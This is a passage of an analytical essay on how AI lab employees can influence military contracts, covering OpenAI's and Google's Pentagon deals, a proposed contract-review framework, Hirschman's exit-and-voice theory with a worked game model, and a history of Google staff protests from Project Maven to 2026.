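The spokesman's statement covers only active contracts, so it doesn't rule out that an earlier contract contained the phrase. OpenAI's denial is broader. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

A low refusal rate may be benign. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. That refusal is sensible for the public, but a model that refuses such requests would be useless to an air force. A researcher who thinks military work is legitimate could reasonably want to remove refusals like this one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". Either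 reading is possible because the document doesn't describe the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

If OpenAI's account is correct, a company got the Pentagon to drop a demand about safeguards only weeks after Hegseth's memo. The inside-influence argument depends on companies being able to do this. But nobody has said who objected. It could equally have been a safety researcher who saw what the phrase would do to the model or a lawyer who didn't want to promise something as vague as "minimal".

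We also can't tell from the phrase's removal how often the model refuses. Even without promising to, OpenAI could supply a model that almost never refuses. Its safety staff could check by giving the public and military models the same few thousand requests and comparing how often each refuses. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, and some of the requests would probably be classified.

### Cleared staff

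Some OpenAI employees will work directly with the military. The company promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government use its models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". According to the contract papers in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the engineers may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run military operations.

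A researcher with a security clearance can see things that their colleagues can't. They might notice that officers are approving the model's suggestions without checking them, or that the model gets worse when intelligence is incomplete. But the engineers' job is to help the military get more out of the model. An engineer who keeps reporting problems may not be welcome for long, and the Pentagon doesn't have to show engineers everything. One of Barak's critics predicted that if the military set out to jailbreak the model, it wouldn't tell OpenAI's engineers.

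The advice the Pentagon wants is also limited. Tillipman reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff they "do not get to make operational decisions", and that the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but didn't want its opinion on whether a particular military action was a good idea. A researcher could therefore say that the model confuses ambulances with military trucks, but not that a strike is wrong. Technical advice can still save lives, but it is of little use to someone who objects that the model works too well, as it might for surveillance.

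Anthropic's experience suggests that having engineers on site doesn't guarantee that a company knows how its tools are being used. Its engineers could monitor queries too, though thezvi couldn't establish whether the contract gave them that right or the Pentagon merely allowed it. An American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know.

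The February contract with OpenAI has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on Google and xAI. The two companies may still have oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

Researchers without a clearance can sometimes advise the Pentagon as well. Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies agreed to comment on the department's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Some of the briefings were unclassified, and a researcher could use them to warn officials about deception or unreliable targeting before anyone had built a system around the model. Khlaaf objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and she would rather the Pentagon relied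 on independent experts. Her objection is a good reason not to give company researchers the final say, but the Pentagon could consult both groups.

Even when a cleared researcher succeeds, hardly anyone will find out. If they persuade a commander not to use the model for a certain task, the task, the reason and the decision may all be classified. Colleagues deciding whether to stay at the company can't tell whether a cleared researcher has prevented several disasters or none.

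### Reviewing deals before the company signs

A company can also review a deal before signing it, when it can still refuse. Tom's Hardware reported that Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review. Two months later, Google signed the classified agreement. Reviewers could judge the contest by its stated purpose, but under any-lawful-use terms they have to approve the model without knowing how the military will use it.

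While he was at Google, Turner drafted a 25-page proposal for dealing with this, but Google didn't adopt it. He has since published a version for any AI company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It sets two standards for how governments may use the company's models and has a group of senior staff check contracts against those standards.

Standard 1 requires "appropriate human control" whenever a system selects and attacks targets. An identifiable person has to reach an independent judgment about each attack. A system that produces suggestions too quickly for people to evaluate fails the standard, even if somebody approves every one. An officer who has to approve 400 targets in a ten-hour shift, for example, has 90 seconds for each. Turner set no minimum time, because reviewers would also consider the complexity of the decisions and the quality of the officer's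 information. The standard doesn't restrict logistics or automatic defenses against incoming missiles.

Standard 2 forbids using bulk data to build profiles or risk scores of people who aren't already under investigation for reasons specific to them. It covers data the government has bought, and it applies regardless of intent. In the example of the suspect's contacts, the analyst would need a judge's approval for each of the 200 Americans before using the model to analyze them individually. People outside the United States get less protection, especially in war zones, but still more than under OpenAI's published terms, which protect only Americans from surveillance.

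Turner also limits where the models can run. The military could use them for targeting or analyzing individuals only where the company could monitor and suspend the system. On isolated networks, the military would get narrow models for tasks such as translation. Researchers would remove other abilities from these models so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile.

A seven-member Review Body would apply the standards. The company's chief scientist would appoint the members. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from outside AI, such as an expert in the law of war. Only two or three would hold top-secret clearances. They would read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary, so that most members stayed free of secrecy rules.

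Suppose the Pentagon wants to use a model to rank targets. The Review Body has ten business days to examine the contract, and can take ten more. If it finds that the contract breaks Standard 1, it tells the chief scientist within two days. The chief scientist then has two days to approve the contract anyway or pass the decision to the chief executive, who can also approve it. Whoever approves it has to explain why in writing. If most of the Review Body still disagrees, the case counts as an override in a yearly report to all the company's AI staff. Any five of the Review Body's seven members can also send a Standard 1 case to the board, which doesn't have to act.

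The Review Body can therefore delay a contract by a few weeks but can't block it. The company needs the Review Body's approval only to remove or weaken its own monitoring or its ability to suspend the service. Managers could still loosen a model's refusals through the normal review process. It seems right to protect monitoring more strictly than refusals, because a company that keeps its monitoring can find out whether loosening a refusal was a mistake.

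The Pentagon would probably have rejected Turner's framework. It had just broken with Anthropic over two limits, and the framework adds an outside auditor and a demand to see the government's legal reasoning wherever a contract allows all lawful uses. People who think elected officials should decide would also object to a company committee judging whether an officer's control is "appropriate". Turner partly addressed this objection, since the company wouldn't dictate military procedures and could retire either standard once Congress passed a law at least as protective.

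The framework also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the Review Body's members and can remove them by giving a written explanation. A chief scientist who wanted the contracts could appoint compliant members. Leaders could abolish the Review Body, but they would have to give all AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

The yearly report would contain numbers but not the details of each case, so staff might learn that leaders had overruled the Review Body three times without learning why. However, an employee assigned to a government deployment could ask about its status. If leaders had overruled a finding against it, the employee would learn which standard was involved and who had made the decision, and the company couldn't require them to keep working on the deployment. For most overrides, the only consequence executives would face is their own staff's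 reaction, so the framework would restrain them only if they expected that reaction to be damaging.

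## Exit, voice and the threat to leave

How much executives fear a staff reaction depends a good deal on whether anyone would leave. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how leaving and complaining affect a declining organization.

When employees exit by taking other jobs, or customers by buying elsewhere, managers see staffing or sales fall but may not learn what went wrong. If four safety researchers leave a lab in one spring, their managers may blame a rival's pay offers. A researcher who uses voice, for example by objecting that a contract lets the military analyze purchased location data, tells managers exactly what to fix, but they can ignore a complaint more easily than a vacancy.

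Hirschman worried that exit weakens voice. The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and complain most effectively, but they are also often the first to leave. When public schools get worse, for example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve them may move their children to private schools. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may even want "some limited opportunities for exit" for their most uncomfortable critics. If all the objectors at a lab resign, the lab will find it easier to sign the next contract.

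Leaving also solves less when an organization harms outsiders. A driver who switches carmakers no longer has to drive the bad car, but parents who leave the public schools still live among people educated there, so Hirschman argued that they can't fully exit. Similarly, a researcher who quits over mass surveillance remains exposed to it. Unless their departure slows the work, leaving quietly does little more than ease their conscience. Hirschman thought people in this position had reason to stay and object, or to leave and keep fighting from outside. Quiet exit makes more sense for a researcher who mainly wants to avoid taking part.

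### When a company has to listen

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models Hirschman's theory, which he didn't formalize himself, as a game between a citizen and a government. The game also fits a researcher and a lab.

The game begins after the lab has taken something from the researcher, for instance by dropping a red line from a contract. Keeping what it took is worth 1 to the lab, and getting it back is worth 1 to the researcher. These are separate scales, so the two amounts needn't be equal in money. The outcome depends on three other numbers:

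- E, the value to the researcher of leaving, where staying silent counts as 0
- c, the cost to the researcher of speaking up
- L, the value to the lab of keeping the researcher

The researcher can leave, stay silent or speak up. If they speak up, the lab either restores the red line or ignores them. If it ignores them, they can then leave or stay.

| Outcome | Researcher gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|
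| Researcher leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Researcher stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| Researcher speaks up, lab restores the red line | 1 − c | L |
| Researcher speaks up, lab ignores them, researcher leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Researcher speaks up, lab ignores them, researcher stays | −c | 1 + L |

Suppose E = 0.4, c = 0.2 and L = 3. If the researcher speaks up and the lab ignores them, the researcher gets 0.2 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so they leave. The lab therefore gets 1 by ignoring them and 3 by restoring the red line, so it restores the line. The researcher gets 0.8 by speaking up, 0.4 by leaving at once and 0 by staying silent, so they speak up.

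This works only if E is above 0 and L is above 1. If E were 0 or less, the researcher wouldn't leave, and the lab could ignore them. If L were 1 or less, the lab would rather lose the researcher than give back what it took.

Unvested shares, which employees forfeit if they leave too early, can change the result. Suppose the researcher would give up $1 million to have the red line back. An E of 0.4 then means leaving is worth $400,000 more to them than staying silent. If leaving would also cost them $500,000 in unvested shares, E falls to −0.1. Once the lab ignores them, they get −0.3 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so they stay. The lab gets 4 by ignoring them and 3 by giving in, so it ignores them. A researcher who foresees this has no reason to speak up, even though they object just as strongly as before. A rival lab could restore their leverage by offering to replace the lost shares.

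A very attractive outside offer can also keep people quiet. When E is above 1 − c, or 0.8 in this example, the researcher prefers leaving at once to speaking up, even if they are certain to win. Hirschman described the same problem with the parents who choose private schools. The most useful critic has an outside offer good enough to make the threat to leave believable, but not so good that they would rather leave than argue.

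Clark and colleagues disagree with Hirschman about how exit affects voice. In their model, exit makes voice effective. They point to East Germany, where most people had put up with the government for decades. In May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and soon crowds were protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. Hirschman later accepted that an important member can strengthen their voice by threatening to leave.

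In practice, neither side knows all of the other's numbers. Suppose the lab thinks there is a probability p that the researcher would leave. With L = 3, ignoring them is worth 4 − 3p on average, and giving in is worth 3, so the lab should give in if p is above one third. A researcher who would never quit can win by bluffing. It is harder to bluff about shares, because the lab knows when they vest. But the lab doesn't know how much the researcher has saved or how strongly they feel.

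The researcher may also be unsure whether the lab would give in. With E = 0.4 and c = 0.2, speaking up before leaving is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third. This explains why sensible people sometimes protest, fail and then resign.

The burden of speaking up can also vary a lot. Hirschman had treated voice as burdensome until the 1970 protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings made him reconsider. Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues may even be enjoyable, but when signing requires no sacrifice, executives learn very little about who would leave.

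### One executive or a hundred engineers

Turner planned his campaign at Google around how much the company needed particular people. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten people who were hard to replace. He eventually concentrated on one, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who helped lead the Gemini project.

Some invented figures show when this reasoning works. Suppose accepting the Pentagon's terms is worth $200 million to Google, and each engineer's departure would cost it $1 million. Losing 100 engineers would cost $100 million, so the group's L would be 0.5, and Google could ignore them. If losing Dean would cost $600 million, his L would be 3.

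However, the engineers' L rises above 1 if each departure costs more than $2 million. That could easily happen if they all leave at once, because their posts would be much harder to refill. Turner's comparison is therefore right about scattered resignations, but less clearly so about a mass departure from one team.

Dean did leave in August, to start an AI company with three other senior Google scientists. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had tried several times to keep them. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed 4.03% lower that day, and the company lost about $180 billion in market value. If even one percent of that loss was due to Dean's departure, he was worth $1.8 billion to the company, nine times the $200 million in the example.

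That calculation is very rough, because Google announced other changes to its AI leadership the same day. 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* also described investors as already worried that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Google didn't lose Dean completely, since Alphabet is investing in his company and supplying it with computing power. There is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon contract.

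Even an executive who is very valuable to the company may lack leverage if refusing the government would be expensive. Suppose Google expected to lose $6 billion through retaliation and lost government business if it turned down the Pentagon. An executive worth $1.8 billion to Google would then have an L of only 0.3. After what happened to Anthropic, Google's leaders had some reason to fear a loss on that scale.

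The executive also has to be willing to leave. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in March, but Turner saw no sign that he threatened to resign before Google signed its own contract. People with great influence at a company have often spent decades building it, and they may like their work and colleagues too much to go, so their E can be below zero even though any lab would hire them.

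Turner preferred to rely on one person because he thought a company could break up a larger group with retention bonuses. Suppose three executives each have an L of 0.4. Together they have 1.2, which is enough to make Google give in. If Google pays one of them $15 million to stay, the other two have only 0.8, and Google can ignore them. The bonus costs far less than the $200 million Google would lose by giving in. Each executive can also predict that another might take the money, so they may never make the threat.

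A group of ten such executives would be harder to buy off, because Google would have to pay eight of them before the remaining two fell below 1. At $15 million each, that would cost $120 million, which is still less than giving in would cost, but it would be hard to do quietly. A bonus could sway a single executive too. Turner's plan depended on Dean already being so rich that more money would hardly affect him.

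Clark and colleagues deliberately assume that a group has already organized, so their game shows how much power a united group has but not whether the group will hold together. Hirschman's worry about easy exit matters here because people who expect to stay at a company for years have more reason to build the trust that a joint threat requires.

### Resignations, strikes and pledges

A quiet resignation deprives the company of someone's work but leaves managers to guess the reason. It suits a person who wants only to stop contributing. It is the weakest way to change a contract, unless the person was hard to replace and managers already know why they left.

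A researcher who resigns publicly tells colleagues, customers and politicians why. This can embarrass the company and encourage others to leave. But once the researcher has gone, the company can't get them back by changing the defense contract, so it has lost its main reason to satisfy them. Threatening to resign therefore usually has more power than resigning. Carrying out the threat still matters, because executives who have seen people leave will take the next threat more seriously.

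A strike can give leverage to people who can't afford to quit. In the game by Clark and colleagues, any loss that voice causes the organization doesn't affect its decision, because the organization bears that loss whether or not it gives in. A strike that ends when the company gives in can change the decision. If the strike reduces the company's payoff by s, ignoring it is worth 1 + L − s and giving in is worth L. The company should give in when s is above 1, even if every striker would rather go back to work than resign.

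Strikes are difficult at an AI lab. American labor law mainly protects strikes over pay and working conditions, so staff who strike over a customer could lose their jobs. AI models can also do part of the strikers' work. And if only the safety researchers strike, the company might release a model with fewer checks, which would harm the people the researchers want to protect. They would do better to strike with the engineers who build the products, or to refuse only work on the disputed contract.

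In a collective pledge, people promise to resign if the company crosses a stated line. The pledge can be written to take effect only once enough people sign, say fifty, so that nobody has to risk their job alone, but this doesn't guarantee that anybody will leave. Suppose 300 engineers sign, and losing each would cost the company $1 million. If the contract is worth $200 million and all of them would leave, their combined L is 1.5. If executives expect only 30% to follow through, L falls to 0.45 and they can ignore the pledge. A pledge from fewer people who have already lined up other jobs could be more effective.

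All of these options work better before a company signs a contract, when it can give in by not signing. Afterwards it may have to break a promise to the Pentagon, so giving in hurts the company more and the staff need a higher L to win.

### Studies of employee activism

Some of the best evidence that employees can change company policy comes from campaigns to win benefits for same-sex partners. In *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004), Nicole Raeburn studied how these benefits spread among Fortune 1000 companies. She found that most companies that adopted them had first faced pressure from groups of gay and lesbian employees.

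Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford studied the same benefits at Fortune 500 companies in *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008). They found that other companies were more likely to adopt the benefits after firms known for resisting activists had done so. When a company with a reputation for giving in to activists changes its policy, others may learn only that activists won again. If this applies to AI, a refusal by xAI would influence the industry more than one by Anthropic, which already had a reputation for caution.

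These campaigns were easier to win than a fight over a military contract. The benefits were fairly cheap, the employees wanted something for themselves and their colleagues, and the Pentagon didn't threaten to blacklist companies that agreed. The studies are good evidence that organized staff can change a policy, but weak evidence of how often they could change one on military contracts.

Clark and colleagues also explain why counting protests can mislead. In a longer version of their game, the organization first decides whether to take anything. If it depends on people who would leave, it takes nothing, and they never have to complain. The most powerful employees may therefore win without a petition or even a meeting, because executives drop ideas they know these people would hate. Open conflict happens when staff have little power or when executives misjudge them.

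A study of open protests could therefore underestimate how much influence employees have. But people who stay can't assume that they are preventing bad contracts behind the scenes, because there could also be no protests if they had no influence. A more informative study would compare how executives treat the same employees' objections before and after a large block of their shares vests. The employees' views and skills would be much the same, but after vesting they would give up less money by leaving.

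### The promise of later influence

Some researchers stay quiet about one contract to keep their influence over a more important decision later. James Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described the same reasoning among American officials during the Vietnam War. He had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966 and had seen many colleagues doubt the war without resigning or saying much.

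Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness was a mixture of skill, style and connections, and officials lost it if they fought the prevailing policy too often. So they gave way on one decision in order to be useful on the next. Even famous, wealthy officials whose careers no longer depended on anyone's approval kept silent to keep their access to power. They could tell themselves that by staying they might prevent a few bad things and perhaps achieve a few good ones.

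Officials who did speak up often became harmless in another way. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, argued against escalation so regularly that his colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to present his case, he presumably felt he had done his duty, they felt they had listened, and the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his boss called him a "favorite dove".

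The government also used doubters to reassure the public. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on the region since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on public relations, such as answering critics' letters and meeting delegations of Quakers and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. A lab could similarly ask a respected safety researcher who had no say in a contract's terms to explain it to worried colleagues.

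Thomson was writing from memory about a policy he had come to oppose, and he couldn't show what would have happened if the doubters had resigned. He acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His account is much better evidence of how people justify staying than of what resigning would have achieved.

Hirschman used Thomson's account to explain why people find it so hard to leave an organization that harms the public. As its policies get worse, it seems more important for someone sensible to remain inside, so the argument for staying strengthens along with the case for leaving. He also thought that a recognized in-house dissenter gives up their best weapon, the threat to resign in protest. In the game's terms, p is close to zero once colleagues are sure that Ball will state his objection and come back next week.

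When a government could cause a catastrophe, Hirschman saw some value in having doubters still in office at the decisive moment, even if they had stayed because they lacked the courage to resign. Many safety researchers would make a similar argument about AI. They may care more about a future decision to release a dangerous model than about the current contract, and they can't influence that decision if they have left.

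The argument for saving influence works only if the researcher eventually uses it. Suppose objecting now has a 20% chance of changing a contract, and changing it is worth 1. Objecting would also halve the researcher's chance of stopping a later decision, from 10% to 5%, and stopping that decision is worth 10. Objecting now then has an expected gain of 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.5, so staying quiet looks better. But if there is only a 30% chance that the researcher would speak up about the later decision, the expected loss falls to 0.15, and they should object now. Each time they stay quiet, they have more reason to doubt that they will speak up next time.

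Objecting may also build influence instead of using it up. A researcher who objects early, with good evidence, can gain a reputation for judgment that makes managers listen later, while one who has never objected may find that nobody asks for their opinion. The officials Thomson described also had fewer alternatives than safety researchers do. He noted that an American official who resigned, unlike a British minister, had no seat in parliament to return to. A safety researcher can often move to a university, a government institute or another lab and continue much the same work, so they have less excuse for treating their present job as their only chance to do good.

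### What did Hassabis's seat produce?

Hassabis has drawn on his own experience to defend staying close to power. He once tried to negotiate a separate legal structure that would give DeepMind some independence from Google, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later said that a governance board probably wouldn't have done the right thing in a crisis, and that principles fixed years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders, so that when a safety question came up he could take part in the discussion and point to a record of shared successes.

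Turner asked what this had achieved. Hassabis was a senior leader throughout Google's negotiation of its Pentagon agreement, yet the reported terms contain no binding limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons. If he couldn't use his seat at the table to secure even one such limit when the issue was this clear, Turner doubted he ever would. Turner also thought an individual in that position faces the same pressures as a board, as well as the influence of shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company.

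Hassabis could answer that outsiders don't know what he prevented. Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, and other proposals may have been dropped before outsiders heard of them. Turner accepted that Hassabis might have averted something worse. But unseen successes can't justify staying on their own. If we take a weak contract as evidence that things could have been worse, and a strong one as evidence that influence works, no contract could count against staying.

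A simpler explanation for the weak terms is that Hassabis may not have wanted much stricter ones. In 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles. He believes in working with democratic governments, so he may not see a contract without binding limits as a failure. Turner's question is a fair test of whether a seat gives objectors influence, but only if the person who holds it objects.

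A safety researcher should therefore find out what a sympathetic executive has asked for before relying on them. If the executive asked for binding limits and was refused, they have less influence than people thought. If they never asked, their influence is untested, and staff might do more good by persuading them to ask than by trusting them.

Executives also change jobs. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) described Hassabis as moving "upstairs" in August. According to 华尔街见闻, he became chairman of the AI lab and chief scientist of Google, and his longtime deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu took over most of his duties. Hassabis now holds the post that Turner's framework depends on, so he could set up something similar, though Google would have to accept more fixed rules than he has tended to favor.

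### Writing down conditions in advance

Researchers who worry about the effectiveness trap can decide beforehand what would make them leave. Someone might write in January that they will resign if the company gives up its right to monitor military use, and give a copy to a friend. If the company gives up that right in June, they will find it harder to persuade themselves that monitoring was never very important.

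A private note can help a researcher avoid self-deception, but only a public promise to leave can influence the lab, because the lab doesn't know about the note. The researcher whose unvested shares reduced E to −0.1 might lose 0.2 in reputation and self-respect by breaking such a promise. If the lab ignored them, they would then get −0.3 by leaving and −0.4 by staying, so they would leave. This makes their threat to leave credible again, and a lab with L = 3 should give in.

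A public promise to resign is also risky, because if L turns out to be below 1, the lab will ignore the researcher, who must then resign at a loss or break their word. Someone whose family depends on their salary may be wise not to make one. They could save enough to live on for a year, wait for a large block of shares to vest, or find out which other employers would hire them. Each of these raises E without a public statement.

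Hassabis's objection to fixed principles applies here too. A researcher who in 2024 ruled out any work on classified networks could reasonably change their mind after learning that the work was mostly translation and logistics. The 2018 weapons pledge, by contrast, was too vague, because it didn't say when signers would have to resign.

The conditions should therefore be things the researcher can observe. "I will leave if the military misuses the model" is nearly useless to someone without a security clearance. Better conditions would be that the company removes its monitoring, orders the researcher to weaken a safeguard they consider essential, or refuses to let anyone independent of the sales team read the full contract. A deadline also helps. A researcher who stays to improve the terms could name one change they expect within six months and resign if it hasn't happened.

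They can still let themselves change their minds, as long as they make it difficult. For example, they could require a new fact, which they would write down and show to a colleague who also objects to the contract but doesn't own shares in the company. "I can do more good later" wouldn't count, because they knew that argument when they set the condition.

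## What dissent changed at Google

Google staff have protested repeatedly against military work since 2018, by petition, open letter, court brief, resignation and union drive, but only the first protest clearly succeeded.

| Episode | Demand | Staff | Method | Result, and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract | Over 4,000 | Petition, then resignations | Google let the contract expire and banned some weapons and surveillance work. The bans lasted until February 2025. |
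| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Drop military contracts | About 200 | Internal letter | No decisive action |
| DeepMind union, since 2025 | Leave US and Israeli military contracts | 1,000 to 1,200 eligible | Union recognition | Ballot still to come |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, February 2026 | Hold to red lines like Anthropic's | About 250 | Petition | Google signed without binding limits. The deal is still in force. |
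| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Open letter | Google signed the same deal anyway |

### Project Maven and the AI principles

More than 4,000 Google employees, including some senior engineers, signed a letter in 2018 demanding that the company end its contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, Truthout reported. Management resisted at first. About a dozen people had resigned by mid-May, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract.

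Google had roughly 85,000 employees, so losing a dozen can't have hurt it much. The resignations probably mattered because executives could no longer assume that everyone who had signed the petition would stay. They also drew press coverage while the protest was spreading. Fortune (2018) described a second petition, aimed at IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as well as Google, and an open letter in which outside researchers warned of a "dangerous alliance" between the industry and one country's military. We can't tell how much each of these contributed, but Google had defended the contract until the protest grew, and its reversal is hard to explain without the staff's opposition.

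Google also published AI principles that June, which listed applications it would not pursue, such as weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The list went further than the petition's main demand because it also covered future contracts. But it didn't rule out military work in general, and it might not even have ruled out Maven. Software that labels trucks in drone footage isn't itself a weapon, and the Pentagon would have denied that its surveillance broke any norms.

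Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his July 2026 account of his campaign, Turner credits the principles for the withdrawal. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit them, but it also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

The bans lasted about six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025, Google removed them in the update that Hassabis co-wrote. The update cited global competition in AI and called on companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes. The revised principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights.

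Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner replied that a principle has to be fixed in advance so that nobody can argue around it when a tempting contract arrives, whereas Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis has a point, since the two versions express similar values, but the bans were the part employees could use. An engineer who objected to a weapons contract in 2019 could say that it broke the company's rules, but by 2026 had to argue that its harms outweighed its benefits, with executives deciding whether the argument was good enough.

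The 2018 protest won a promise from Google that lasted six years, which is a long time for a petition's result. But the protest won no means of enforcing that promise, so Google could undo it with a blog post.

### A letter and a union drive at DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. According to Turner, Google promised at the time that the lab's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Ten years later, some of the lab's staff thought Google was breaking that promise.

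In a letter dated 16 May 2024, about 200 DeepMind workers, or 5% of the lab, urged the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that they wanted Google to review military customers' use of DeepMind's technology and set up a new governance body. The workers linked to reports alleging that the Israeli military used AI for surveillance and targeting, but they did not name a particular war.

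The public didn't hear of the letter until Time magazine reported it on 23 August. By then the signers had waited three months, and Google had taken no decisive action. Google removed the weapons and surveillance bans less than nine months after the letter was dated.

That decision led some DeepMind staff to start organizing a union, according to a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). British law can require a company to negotiate with a union that has enough support, whereas executives can ignore a letter. The union drive still had no formal standing a year later, when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept terms allowing any lawful use.

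### The 2026 campaign

Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement, not the Pentagon. After federal immigration officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January 2026, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition about those sales, so he looked for someone it couldn't ignore and settled on Jeff Dean.

In early February, Dean suggested that Turner email the executives Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch in March. By then, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had given Turner a more urgent goal.

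On 26 February, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel calling on Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organizing directly in large channels, so he wrote to those people privately and asked them to sign a petition to Dean. With the help of a few friends, he had about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division within a day or two. The petition asked for protection from surveillance for Americans only, to match Anthropic's red lines. Turner now regrets giving up part of what he wanted before negotiations began.

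Dean did act, though not on Google's own contract. In March, the nonprofit Protect Democracy organized a brief to the court hearing Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, in which AI professionals from rival labs argued that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Eighteen DeepMind employees signed it, eight of them recruited by Turner. Dean signed too, breaking publicly with Google's silence. Google didn't file a brief of its own, although Turner had urged its lawyers to. He warned them that if the government could blacklist Anthropic for refusing its terms, it could threaten Google with the same in every later negotiation.

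Senior managers told Turner not to worry, saying that the leadership shared his concerns and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected Google to sign one, citing its many government contracts, its antitrust troubles and its record of giving in when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of them. If the managers were sincere, they had misjudged their own company. Their reassurance also gave worried colleagues a reason to wait at the one time when objecting might have helped.

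Turner took his proposal for reviewing government contracts to the lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner won't discuss the rest of the conversation. Turner had also found several senior employees who indicated they would back Dean if he took a stand with Pichai, but Turner saw no sign that Dean ever did.

On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him on to members of their team, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that he wouldn't get an answer for months. The Pentagon's deadline for new contract terms was 8 July. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the policy staff stopped replying. He acknowledges that they may have had a legitimate reason he doesn't know about. The proposal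 was still waiting for an answer when Google signed.

The last attempt was much more public. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) described a letter asking Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified work. More than 600 people signed it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents who signed by name, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. According to the letter, Google could only guarantee that it wouldn't be associated with serious harm by rejecting every classified workload. Turner signed it, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong line to draw.

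News of the deal came out the same day. Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night from a group chat. The contract let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, and its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons weren't binding.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

The 2018 petition had far more support. Nearly 5% of employees at Google's parent company signed it, compared with about half of one percent this time, even counting the 1,000 or so who had signed by early May. The share fell partly because the company now has more than twice as many employees.

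Suppose, for illustration, that executives expect 2% of a petition's signers to leave and that each departure would cost Google $1 million. They would then expect to lose $80 million if 4,000 employees signed and $12 million if 600 did. Google should give in only if the contract is worth less than the expected loss.

Google also had much more reason to accept the contract in 2026, because refusing it had become dangerous. In 2018 Google risked losing a customer. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Google had to consider whether the government would do the same to it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, pointed out that Google could defend itself by citing this legal and business risk and the fact that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

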